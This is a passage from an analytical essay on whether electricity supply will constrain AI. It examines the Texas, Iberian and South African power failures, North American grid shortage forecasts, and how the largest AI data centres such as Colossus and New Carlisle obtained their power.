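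The comparison is imperfect because some data centres never lost grid power, and one in the town of Bryan was exempt from cuts because it housed emergency services. The operators who spoke to DCD also had a commercial interest in sounding reliable. DCD's *Texas power crisis* reports two exceptions: the healthcare company Availity's data centre, which was down for 11 hours, and the City of Austin's own data centre.

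Fuel was the main worry. Local suppliers had no electricity to pump diesel into their trucks, so Digital Realty's deliveries came from outside the state on icy roads, sometimes at five miles an hour. One manager had heard that an Equinix site in Dallas was down to its last eight hours of fuel. The site stayed online, but a slightly longer storm might have shut it down.

These sites were also small by the standards of AI. A Houston building run by Netrality had 65,000 gallons of diesel, enough for seven to ten days, which implies a load of about 4 to 6 megawatts if its generators burned a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt AI site would burn the same amount in an hour. The experience of 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the largest AI sites could run on diesel for days.

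During another big winter storm, in January 2026, the US energy secretary authorised three grid operators and utilities, including ERCOT, to tell data centres and other large businesses to switch to backup power to free grid power for others, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). He estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of such backup generation. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) reports that some Texan data centres and cryptocurrency miners also cut their use voluntarily. AI companies may therefore have to stop using grid power during an emergency even if their own connection still works.

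### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian grid failed because of too much voltage rather than too little generation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened a 49-member panel to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

That morning, solar and wind farms in south-western Spain were producing a lot of power. Voltage started to vary noticeably at about 10:30, and later the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. Staff had to reconnect these by hand, and by 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

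The cascade then took about half a minute.

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, a further 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnected across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe as its frequency dropped.
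- By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.
- At 12:33:29, the blackout was complete, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

The first three losses of generation totaled only about 2,000 megawatts, while Spain alone was using more than 25,000. Automatic load shedding worked as intended but couldn't stop the collapse. Cutting off customers had restored the balance between supply and demand in Texas, but in Spain it also reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

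The panel found no single cause. Spain let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, which left little margin before generators disconnected; Portugal's limit was 420. Some conventional power plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no penalty. Most solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they did less to hold the voltage down when their output dropped. Many plants also had protective settings that disconnected them too readily. Digital Substation says that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules.

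PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The findings broadly support him, although solar and wind farms were the first to disconnect and the rules gave them no role in controlling voltage. Spain did not run out of energy. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's official summary, says that the technology to carry out the panel's recommendations already exists.

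Operators restored supply in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, both less than 0.2 per cent of a year.

Equinix said in a statement carried by BeBeez that its Spanish and Portuguese data centres ran throughout the blackout. Small data centres were among the services that went off over the following hours, according to Beck Peccoz (2025) in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*. Fuel was again a problem, because petrol stations had no power and traffic jams made it impossible to refill tanker trucks. emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out* describes a study in which University of Kassel researchers found that backup diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail hours into the blackout. Nobody had previously reported the failure, according to the non-profit Internet Society's *When the lights went out*, which is one reason to be wary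 of operators' own accounts.

Most people lost the internet because their homes and phone masts had no power. Belson (2025), in *Sin Luz, Sin Internet*, used data from the web-services company Cloudflare to show that traffic in Spain fell by 66 per cent within 30 minutes. Beck Peccoz estimates that mobile data kept working for about two hours and phone calls for about four. But Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, found that the connections between networks hardly changed, based on data from more than 1,400 links worldwide, including some in Spain and Portugal. A chatbot running in a Spanish data centre could have kept serving users in Germany while few people in Madrid could reach it.

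### South Africa's years of scheduled cuts

A blackout is over in a day or so, but some countries have been short of power for years. South Africa's electricity comes mostly from Eskom, a state-owned utility whose old coal plants kept breaking down. When too many were out of service, Eskom cut power to some customers in stages. Each stage removes about 1,000 megawatts of demand, and utilities rotate the cuts among districts.

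| Year | Hours of load shedding | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,169 | about 13% of the year |
| 2022 | — | worse than 2021, with over 80% of it in the second half |
| 2023 | almost 7,000 | cuts on 335 days |
| 2024 | 1,640 | 4,126 GWh shed, all before April |
| 2025 | — | 749 GWh shed, the last of it in mid-May |
| 2026, to 15 May | 0 | a full year without cuts |

The 2021 figure comes from McLeod's *South Africa’s load shedding crisis laid bare* (2022), and the hours for 2023 and 2024 come from The Outlier (2025), a data-journalism outlet. The state research council CSIR compiled the 2022 comparison, and BusinessTech's *The dark side of Eskom’s miraculous turnaround* (2025) reports its energy figures for 2024 and 2025. The latest news comes from Ndlovu's *South Africa marks a full year without load shedding* (2026), which also reports that Eskom's own modelling shows cuts could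 return by the end of the decade.

The hours count all the time when Eskom was cutting off at least some customers, so each customer was without power for much less. Suppose a site was cut off for a quarter of those hours in 2023, two hours at a time. It would have lost power about 875 times, for 1,750 hours, or 20 per cent of the year. If it had no backup and needed four hours to restart a training run after each cut, it would have been idle for 60 per cent of the year. AI training under such a schedule would need generators or batteries.

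The national statistics don't separate data centres from other customers, but one can estimate what backup power would cost them. A 100-megawatt site that ran on diesel for 1,750 hours, a fifth of the year, would burn about 44 million litres, or 1,250 tanker loads. If diesel costs 20 rand a litre, the fuel alone costs 5 rand per kilowatt-hour. The average South African tariff from April 2025 was 1.96 rand, according to Polity's *Electricity demand fell again last year amid rapid growth of solar installations* (2025). Diesel would therefore raise the site's annual energy bill by about 30 per cent, or 530 million rand (roughly $30 million at 18 rand to the dollar).

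Batteries would suit short, frequent cuts better. Running the site through a two-hour cut takes 200 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost about $40 million at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. The batteries would pay for themselves in about a year and a half of cuts like those of 2023. But they have to recharge from the same grid, so they shift a shortage to other hours and other customers rather than end it.

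Electricity stayed expensive after the cuts stopped. Tariffs rose 190 per cent in the decade from 2014, and Polity's figures imply a rise of two-thirds after inflation. For the 100-megawatt site, that adds nearly 690 million rand a year, which is more than the extra cost of diesel in the worst year of load shedding. Both sums are small compared with the billions of dollars that 100 megawatts of AI chips and equipment would cost.

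Estimates of the damage to the whole economy are less reliable. Ginindza (2025) reported, citing the CSIR, that load shedding cost South Africa 2.8 trillion rand in 2023. That would be about two-fifths of GDP, which is hard to believe because the economy didn't shrink that year.

South African businesses and households responded by investing in their own power. The country imported 4,343 megawatts of Chinese solar panels in 2023. At a typical yield for a sunny country, these would generate about 7 TWh a year, more than all the energy Eskom shed in 2024, though only in daylight. Private generation helped reduce demand for Eskom's electricity by 3 per cent in 2024. CSIR says that lower demand and better performance from the coal plants eliminated load shedding from April 2024.

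It is harder to show that the shortage sent data-centre investment abroad. BusinessTech reports that the tariff increases pushed customers away from Eskom, but customers can leave Eskom by installing solar panels without leaving the country. For an AI company, higher running costs would probably matter less than the difficulty of getting a grid connection. A one-gigawatt site would have added a stage to South Africa's load shedding, and few governments would approve that while voters were losing power. A company that can build anywhere has a strong reason to go elsewhere, so a chronic shortage in one country is more likely to move large AI projects than to prevent them.

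Smaller computing services usually stay and pay for generators. In Lebanon, which has also had chronic outages, generators are the main source of power for most internet infrastructure. The Internet Society's Lebanese chapter estimated in 2022 that one day without the internet would cost the economy as much as six months of diesel for the country's transmission stations. Even a poor country will try to find fuel when losing the internet would cost so much more.

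### A long failure in several regions at once

In each case, the affected region could get help from places that still had power. Texas received diesel from other states. Neighbouring grid operators shed far less load than ERCOT, partly because areas further east that had escaped the cold sent them nearly 13,000 megawatts. The rest of Europe's grid was almost undisturbed when Spain and Portugal lost power. South Africa could buy solar panels from China.

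None of the cases investigated involved the United States, Taiwan and South Korea all being short of power for months. In such a shortage, data centres would run out of diesel within days, and companies would have nowhere else to send their computing work. A long failure in Taiwan alone could be nearly as bad for the supply of new chips. If its factories stopped for three months, the world would lose most of a quarter's output of leading AI processors, and restarting the factories would take longer still.

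This objection identifies a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that such a failure is likely. A cascade can't spread from Texas to Taiwan because no power line connects them. Simultaneous failures would need a common cause, such as a major war, a coordinated cyberattack, a severe solar storm or a worldwide fuel shortage, and we can't estimate the probability of these from blackout investigations. Several of these causes would also harm AI companies in ways that have little to do with electricity.

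A worldwide decline in net energy would resemble South Africa's shortage more than a blackout, except that companies couldn't escape it by building in another country, and cheap imported equipment would be harder to get. South Africa's recovery is therefore weak evidence about a global shortage. But its shortage began with badly performing power plants and eased when those plants ran better and customers installed solar panels, which is not the course expected under the net-energy claim.

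## Official forecasts of electricity shortage

South Africa had too little working generating capacity for years. Several North American grid bodies now forecast shortages too, and name data centres as a main cause. But by "shortage", planners mean something much milder than South Africa's power cuts.

### How planners decide whether a grid has enough capacity

The simplest measure is the reserve margin, the generating capacity above expected peak demand as a percentage of that demand. A grid with 115 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15 per cent. The spare capacity covers breakdowns, unusual weather and forecast errors.

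Most North American planners use the "one day in ten years" standard to decide how much spare capacity is enough. They simulate the grid over thousands of possible years, each with its own weather and random breakdowns, and count the days when supply falls short of demand. The grid passes if it averages no more than 0.1 such days a year.

This is a strict test. If a typical shortage lasted five hours, a grid that barely passed would be short of electricity for half an hour a year on average, or 0.006 per cent of the time, and even then its operators would cut off only some customers. A grid that ran short ten times as often, on one day a year, would still supply everyone in full more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

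Planners also have to decide how much of each plant's capacity to count. They credit each source with the share of its full output that they expect in the hours when the grid is most at risk. For solar panels on a winter night, that share is zero. PJM (2026), Virginia's grid operator, calls the credited amount unforced capacity.

The result can depend heavily on the credits. Suppose a grid has a forecast peak demand of 100 GW and a target reserve margin of 15 per cent. The credits below are illustrative.

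| Source | Full capacity (GW) | Credit, late summer afternoon | Counted (GW) | Credit, winter night | Counted (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, coal and nuclear | 90 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| Solar | 40 | 30% | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| Wind | 30 | 15% | 4.5 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Batteries | 20 | 60% | 12 | 25% | 5 |
| Total | 180 | | 118.5 | | 99.5 |
| Reserve margin | 80% | | 18.5% | | −0.5% |

The grid has ample capacity with the summer credits, but the same fleet can't quite meet the expected peak with the winter credits. Batteries lose credit in winter because cold spells last longer than hot afternoons. A battery that can run at full output for four hours can average only 27 per cent of that output over 15 hours.

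Texas has a dispute of this kind. Its grid operator, ERCOT, raised the credit for batteries from 26 per cent in its January 2026 outlook to 58 per cent in its January 2027 outlook. Life:Powered (2026), in *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem*, calculated that the state's reserve margin is 10.1 per cent with the new credit, the same as last winter, but only 6.7 per cent with the old one. Life:Powered is a campaign for more gas, coal and nuclear plants, and it made other adjustments, such as measuring against the highest winter demand on record. But it has a good point about long cold nights. During the worst night of the January 2026 storm, Texan batteries averaged about 6 per cent of their full output. They could have supplied somewhat more, since demand never rose high enough for the grid to need everything they had.

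The same analysis warns against relying on reserve margins at all. Texas had an expected margin of 17.5 per cent before the storm of February 2021, when its grid came within minutes of total collapse. It had 10.1 per cent in January 2026 and got through that month's storm without rolling cuts. A reserve margin is little help when a large share of power plants fail for the same reason, as happened in 2021. Life:Powered acknowledges that the plants have performed much better in recent storms.

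### NERC's forecasts for North America

NERC, the reliability body, publishes a ten-year forecast every year and a seasonal one before each summer and winter. It divides most of North America into 23 areas. An area has "elevated" risk if it has enough power for a normal peak but might run short in extreme weather. It has "high" risk if it misses its regulator's reserve margin target or fails a test that roughly matches a limit of one day of shortage in ten years.

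POWER Magazine reported that 13 of the 23 areas in the ten-year forecast released in January 2026 have an elevated or high risk of shortage at some point before the end of 2030. The high-risk areas include PJM, Texas, parts of the West and MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Kearney and McLaughlin reported in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand* that by 2030 the reserve margin would fall from nearly 30 per cent to about 14 per cent in PJM, and from 11 to 4 per cent in MISO.

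The main reason is that NERC has raised its forecast of demand very quickly. The figures come from NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*.

| Edition | Growth in summer peak demand over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 55 GW |
| 2023 | 80 GW |
| 2024 | 132 GW |
| 2025 | 224 GW |

The latest figure equals 24 per cent of the 2025 peak, according to Utility Dive. Winter peaks should grow even more, by about 245 GW. Over the same ten years, owners have confirmed or announced the closure of plants that supply 105 GW at peak. NERC attributes the growth in demand largely to new data centres. John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, called the report "not a prediction of failure but an early warning" in a statement carried by Switchgear Magazine. He considers the risks manageable if new plants open on schedule.

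The near-term outlook has improved. In its assessment for the winter of 2026–27, published in November 2026, NERC rated three areas at elevated risk, down from seven a year earlier, and none at high risk. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) lists the three as Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the American Southeast. Expected peak demand rose by 21 GW in a year, but capacity rose by more than 26 GW. According to the Greek energy site iEnergeia, about 9 GW of the new capacity is batteries and about the same amount is gas.

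FERC, the federal regulator, was less optimistic than NERC about the same winter. It found that the country had more generation than the year before but a smaller margin for error, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). FERC and NERC could both be right. Adding 26 GW of capacity for 21 GW of demand leaves more gigawatts to spare, but it lowers the percentage margin where it was already above 24 per cent. FERC also looks only at the United States, while two of NERC's three elevated-risk areas are in Canada.

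Fuel shortages are a separate risk. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reported that parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could run short in extreme weather if pipelines or power lines were full. According to POWER Magazine, NERC had pointed out a year earlier that power plants can't store much gas on site. A gas plant can therefore count fully towards the reserve margin and still lack fuel in extreme cold.

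Supply could still fall short over the next ten years, despite one good winter. If winter peaks grow by 245 GW in that time and 105 GW of plants close, the continent will need about 35 GW of new dependable capacity a year, before any allowance for reserves. The 26 GW added last year is well below that. Owners may postpone many of the closures, which would reduce the need.

### PJM's two failed auctions

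PJM holds capacity auctions about two years ahead, in which it pays power plants to promise to be available and some customers to promise to use less. The July 2026 auction covered the year that begins in June 2028. Including supply that utilities arranged themselves, the region had 149,182 megawatts of credited capacity for that year, 6,831 megawatts (4.4 per cent) less than the one-day-in-ten-years standard required.

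The previous auction, for 2027–28, fell 6,516 megawatts short. According to the blogger mestes (2026), in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*, that was the first such failure in 22 years of auctions.

A failed auction doesn't mean that PJM expects to be unable to meet demand. It still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 per cent in 2028–29. The size of the shortfall implies that it wanted about 20 per cent. For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 megawatts of capacity against a peak of about 147,500, a margin of 24 per cent, although that peak would be a winter record. (The figure of 182,426 megawatts is operational capacity, so one can't compare it directly with the credited capacity in the auction.)

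The auction price reached its legal maximum of $325 per megawatt-day for credited capacity. At that price, a gigawatt costs about $119 million a year, which would add about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 1 GW data centre that ran all year. An AI company can easily pay that, but households are more likely to object. Capacity payments totalled $16.4 billion in the latest auction, compared with $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion in a series of earlier ones. The maximum price protects households, but it also limits what PJM can offer potential builders of power plants. PJM says the limit doesn't solve the underlying imbalance.

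PJM therefore asked FERC to let it hold an additional "backstop" auction. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM thinks data-centre demand in its region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, about ten times the present shortfall. PJM also said the plan would work only if states protected ordinary customers from the cost.

### New York and Britain

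New York's grid operator forecast in November 2026 that the state would be about 225 megawatts short in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts short by 2036 (Walton 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). The 2033 shortfall is less than 1 per cent of the state's peak demand, and a mild recession could reduce demand that year by more than that. A mild recession would be less likely to eliminate the 2036 shortfall.

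In *New York Needs to Stop Closing Dependable Power Plants*, Caiazza (2026), a long-standing critic of the state's climate policy, describes the assumptions behind the forecast in useful detail. The grid operator assumes that data centres will add 1,700 megawatts of demand and industrial sites another 1,000. It also assumes that plants with a capacity of 1,471 megawatts will close, some because state law requires it. Either the data centres or the closures would be almost enough to explain the statewide shortfall of 2036, so it makes little sense to blame only one.

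New York City is in a worse position than the state as a whole. By 2036, it could be 1,850 megawatts short for 15 hours in a row on a summer day, which is too long for four-hour batteries to cover well. The grid operator also counts on only 5 per cent of full output from solar and 15 per cent from onshore wind. The statewide shortfall would begin sooner than the headline forecast if neighbouring grids had nothing to sell beyond their current contracts, or if those contracts lapsed. Without the contracted imports, it could begin in 2028.

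Britain uses a different standard, an average of no more than three hours of shortage a year. Its grid operator put the margin for the winter of 2025–26 at 6.1 GW, about 10 per cent of peak demand. The operator counts imports through undersea cables as supply, but critics doubt they would arrive in a cold, windless week that also affected neighbouring countries. As in the Texan dispute about batteries, both sides accept that the equipment exists but disagree about how much it would deliver on the worst day.

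### The Department of Energy's 2025 study

The US Department of Energy's July 2025 study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*, was far more alarming. It concluded that outages could become 100 times as frequent by 2030, rising from single-digit hours a year to more than 800. That total includes hours in which operators cut off only some customers, as South Africa's figures do. At 9 per cent of the year, it would begin to resemble South Africa's.

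The study assumed that data centres would add 50 GW of demand by 2030 and that 104 GW of dependable plants would close. It also assumed that 209 GW of new capacity would come online, of which only 22 GW could run in any weather. Outage hours in its model rose more than thirtyfold even if no plants closed, so the closures explain only part of the result.

Critics objected mainly that the study counted only new plants that were already well advanced. Few projects due in 2029 or 2030 had reached that stage in 2025, so supply in the model almost stopped growing after 2026 while demand kept rising. This method is reasonable for estimating what would happen if nobody responded to the shortage, but it makes a poor forecast, because developers who see high prices have several years to build. The study also counted closures that owners had only announced and could still cancel if electricity became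 more valuable.

The assumptions behind these forecasts matter because the Department of Energy uses the forecasts to keep old plants open. It issued more than 40 emergency orders to do so between May 2025 and spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). The orders delayed the closure of at least 4.4 GW of coal plants. One order declared an emergency in the Pacific Northwest, based on the elevated rating that NERC had given the area for the winter of 2025–26. But the same NERC assessment, which the order quotes, found "sufficient capacity in the area for expected peak conditions". The state of Washington asked the department to reconsider. According to Utility Dive, the department's lawyers have also told a court that such emergencies need not be imminent.

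NERC did not rate the Pacific Northwest as being at elevated risk for the following winter. The orders may have helped improve the national outlook, but probably not by much. NERC left the plants that the orders kept open out of its count for the summer of 2026, and the number of areas at elevated risk that summer still fell from six to three.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known failed forecast dates from 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet could need half of all American electricity within about a decade. In 2023, data centres used a little over 4 per cent. Including home computers and phones would raise that share, but nowhere near to half. Huber and Mills were right that people would use vastly more computing, but they didn't foresee how much less energy each calculation would need.

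Efficiency gains could make today's forecasts too high in the same way, but there is less reason to expect this. Planners in 1999 extrapolated from office computers, whereas planners today can see the data centres under construction. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling very fast (see the first section), but total consumption has still risen.

Official forecasts have also been too low. If NERC's latest ten-year figure is about right, its 2022 figure for growth was three-quarters too low. A utility that trusted the 2022 forecast would have had little reason to order a gas turbine, and would now be waiting behind the utilities that ordered one.

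Forecasters depend mostly on what customers tell their utilities, which can be unreliable. A developer who wants one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection and build with whichever answers first. Each utility can then count the same project in its own future demand. New York's operator has requests from large customers for more than 14,000 megawatts but includes only 2,700, about a fifth, in its main forecast. This discount is sensible, but nobody knows whether the right share is a tenth or a third. NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC gets its projections of demand and supply from the areas it assesses. NERC therefore can't easily correct such errors.

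Even real projects often start late. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, forecast that demand in Texas would rise 14 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. It later lowered the figure because large customers were connecting more slowly than expected. Supply has also surprised forecasters. A few months after NERC rated MISO high-risk, Utility Dive reported that MISO's outlook had improved because planned additions were outpacing the growth in demand.

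The fairest test of a shortage forecast would be the number of actual emergencies. The department's 40-odd orders are a bad measure of this, because each order lasts for a limited time and the department renews many of them for the same plant. New York has a more useful count. Its grid operator expects to rely on emergency procedures, such as calling for extra imports before cutting anyone off, on about 3.5 days in 2027 and 21 days a year by 2036. In 2026, operators had already used emergency actions on many more days than 3.5. New York's planners, at least, seem to have been too optimistic about how often the grid would be under strain. They were not wrong about blackouts, which emergency procedures exist to prevent.

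### Who loses power first

A shortage hurts AI companies only if they are among the customers who lose power. Utilities have traditionally rotated power cuts among neighbourhoods, and large customers have reduced their use only if they had agreed to.

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, changing the rules mainly for new customers that need 75 megawatts or more, which includes any large AI data centre. Sites that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, can also tell large sites with their own generators to run them, or to use less power, before it cuts off households. Developers must also disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in the state, which makes duplicate requests easier to identify.

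PJM is working on what it calls "connect and manage" rules. Broadly, these would let a large new customer, such as a data centre, connect before there is enough generation to serve it if it agrees to be cut back first when supplies are tight.

The federal government can authorise a similar arrangement at short notice, as it did when it let grid operators move data centres to backup generators during the storm of January 2026. NERC's winter assessment lists this as a last resort for areas that are running short. The energy secretary estimated at the time that there was 35 GW of backup generation, five times PJM's shortfall for 2028–29. Some of it is outside PJM's region and some would fail to start, but a small part would cover the hours in which PJM might run short.

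Being first in line for power cuts does an AI company little harm. Suppose a 1 GW site has to leave the grid for 50 hours a year, far more than the one-day-in-ten-years standard implies. Without generators, it loses 0.6 per cent of its computing time, plus the time it takes to restart. With diesel generators, it burns about 12.5 million litres of fuel, which would cost about $12.5 million at $1 a litre. Fifty hours spread over ten or more short cuts would be mostly a nuisance, but refuelling could fail if they came in one long stretch during an ice storm.

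### What a forecast shortage would mean for AI

Shortage forecasts are partly circular as evidence about AI, because NERC, PJM and New York's grid operator all assume that a certain number of data centres will open, then calculate whether the grid can serve them along with everyone else. If the data centres don't open, most of the shortage disappears. A forecast shortfall is therefore a rough estimate of how much demand the grid can't serve to its usual standard. It doesn't show whether data centres or other customers will bear the consequences.

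The effect of PJM's 2028–29 auction shortfall on AI depends heavily on rules that regulators were still writing at the end of 2026. If data centres that need about 7 GW agreed to leave the grid whenever supplies were short, the rest of the region would meet the standard, and those data centres could still run for nearly the whole year. If PJM instead refused to connect them, AI companies would lose 7 GW of sites or have to build them elsewhere.

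The forecasts also give little support to the net-energy claim. None of them foresees a decline in the energy available to the country as a whole, and NERC's ten-year figures describe demand growing faster than companies are likely to build. The plants, batteries and fuel are mostly things that someone could supply with more time or more money. (A believer in the net-energy claim could reply that ten years is too short a period to show the decline, which is fair, but then these forecasts can't count in favour of the claim either.)

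Official forecasts also leave out some things that matter to AI companies. NERC's forecasts cover most of North America but not Taiwan, where a shortage would do the most damage to the supply of chips. They measure whether a region has enough generation, so they can show that it does even while a particular site there waits years for a transformer. A data centre that generates all its own power is not counted in the grid's demand.

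A utility can also prevent a forecast shortfall by making new customers wait for power. It would then avoid blackouts and meet its reliability standard, but an AI company among those customers would get its power a few years late.

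## Records of how fast power has been added

Forecasts of shortage depend on planners' assumptions about what companies will build. Records of what companies have already built support part of the speed claim. AI companies wait years for some kinds of power, but their largest sites have kept growing, and one of the two largest grew very fast by getting most of its power from outside the grid.

### How large the biggest sites have become

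In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the most power of any AI supercomputer, at 13 megawatts. Epoch AI puts Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, at 280 megawatts. Since then the record has passed back and forth between two newer sites: New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, and Colossus 2, also in Memphis.

| Date | Largest site by power | Megawatts |
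|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit | 13 |
| Early 2025 | Colossus 1 | 280 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

All the figures come from Epoch AI. The first two are from an older dataset and may include cooling, while those from June 2025 onwards cover only computing equipment. The record doubled about every 16 months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every ten months from June 2025 to November 2026. Compute at the largest site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 according to Epoch AI, partly because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

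Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle might therefore be the larger of the two, but an error of that size can't explain a tripling in 17 months. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total of 15.7 GW of computing equipment, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads.

Sites now under construction imply slower growth in the record. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 21 months. But Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 megawatts in under 16 months, so a site not yet under construction could still hold the record in 2028.

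### How xAI powered Colossus

New Carlisle relies on the utility grid, whereas two of xAI's three data centres in the Memphis area run off-grid, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Comparing the two record-holders gives a rough idea of how much time xAI saved. New Carlisle took 25 months from the first land clearing to reach 910 megawatts, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. xAI took about ten months less to reach a similar size, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Some of the difference is unrelated to power, because xAI started with an existing building.

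xAI had worked out its method at the first Colossus. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the local utility and its supplier approved 150 megawatts at first and planned another 150 for later, after further substation work. xAI also agreed to let the utility reduce its supply when the grid was under stress. To avoid waiting, it brought in mobile gas generators, and it switched the site on in September 2024, four months after the first ones arrived, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. It also built its own substations, at $24 million each. Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything* says that this cut the utility's usual 12 to 18 months to 97 days.

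At its peak the site had 35 turbines. The economist Paul Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, quotes Politico as reporting that none of the turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The surrounding part of Memphis already led Tennessee in emergency hospital visits for asthma. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

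For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that state regulators let xAI run gas turbines there for a year without a permit, reasoning that the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile" because they stood on trailers. Satellite images show the turbines in place by September 2025 and apparently connected in October, when the first 239 megawatts of computing equipment started up. xAI also installed large batteries beside the data centre, and these can smooth swings in its demand.

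The number of turbines kept rising, from 27 in April 2026 to 69 by October. In March the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. The permanent turbines arrived late, so regulators let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Even a company that avoids the grid may have to wait for equipment. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started making its own turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

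The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the Southaven plant without air permits. In its complaint, it estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides (which cause smog) and 19 tons of formaldehyde (which causes cancer) a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Other reports give the NAACP's figures as more than 5,000 and 47 tons, perhaps because those figures cover more turbines. All of these figures are allegations about potential emissions, which the NAACP
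 has estimated rather than measured.

The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, citing national security. The judge refused on 19 October, and on 30 October she also rejected xAI's argument that the turbines are exempt because they are mobile. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether it must stop using the turbines while the case continues. xAI said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. If the court ordered xAI to shut the turbines down before then, Colossus 2 could lose much of its power.

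Few companies have relied on on-site power as much as xAI. According to Latitude Media (2026), only 3 per cent of the data centres planned to open in 2026 were due to run entirely on their own power, while more than half were due to use the grid. However, sites with on-site or mixed power tend to be larger. They make up less than a tenth of the projects tracked by the research firm Sightline Climate, but nearly half of the announced capacity.

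### Where the waiting time goes

A developer who wants grid power applies to the utility, which studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the load. If they can't, someone has to build more, which takes land, permits and transformers. The developer can avoid most of this by building a gas plant on site, but that requires turbines, a pipeline and an air permit.

Estimates of the waits come from several sources. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) is a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) argues that electricity is now the main constraint on AI.

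| What the developer is waiting for | Wait | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | IEA |
| Transformer | 4–5 years | Kennedy |
| Most other critical equipment | over 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Some large gas turbines | over 5 years | The Vanguard USA |
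| Substation built by the Memphis utility | 12–18 months | Infrastructure Research |

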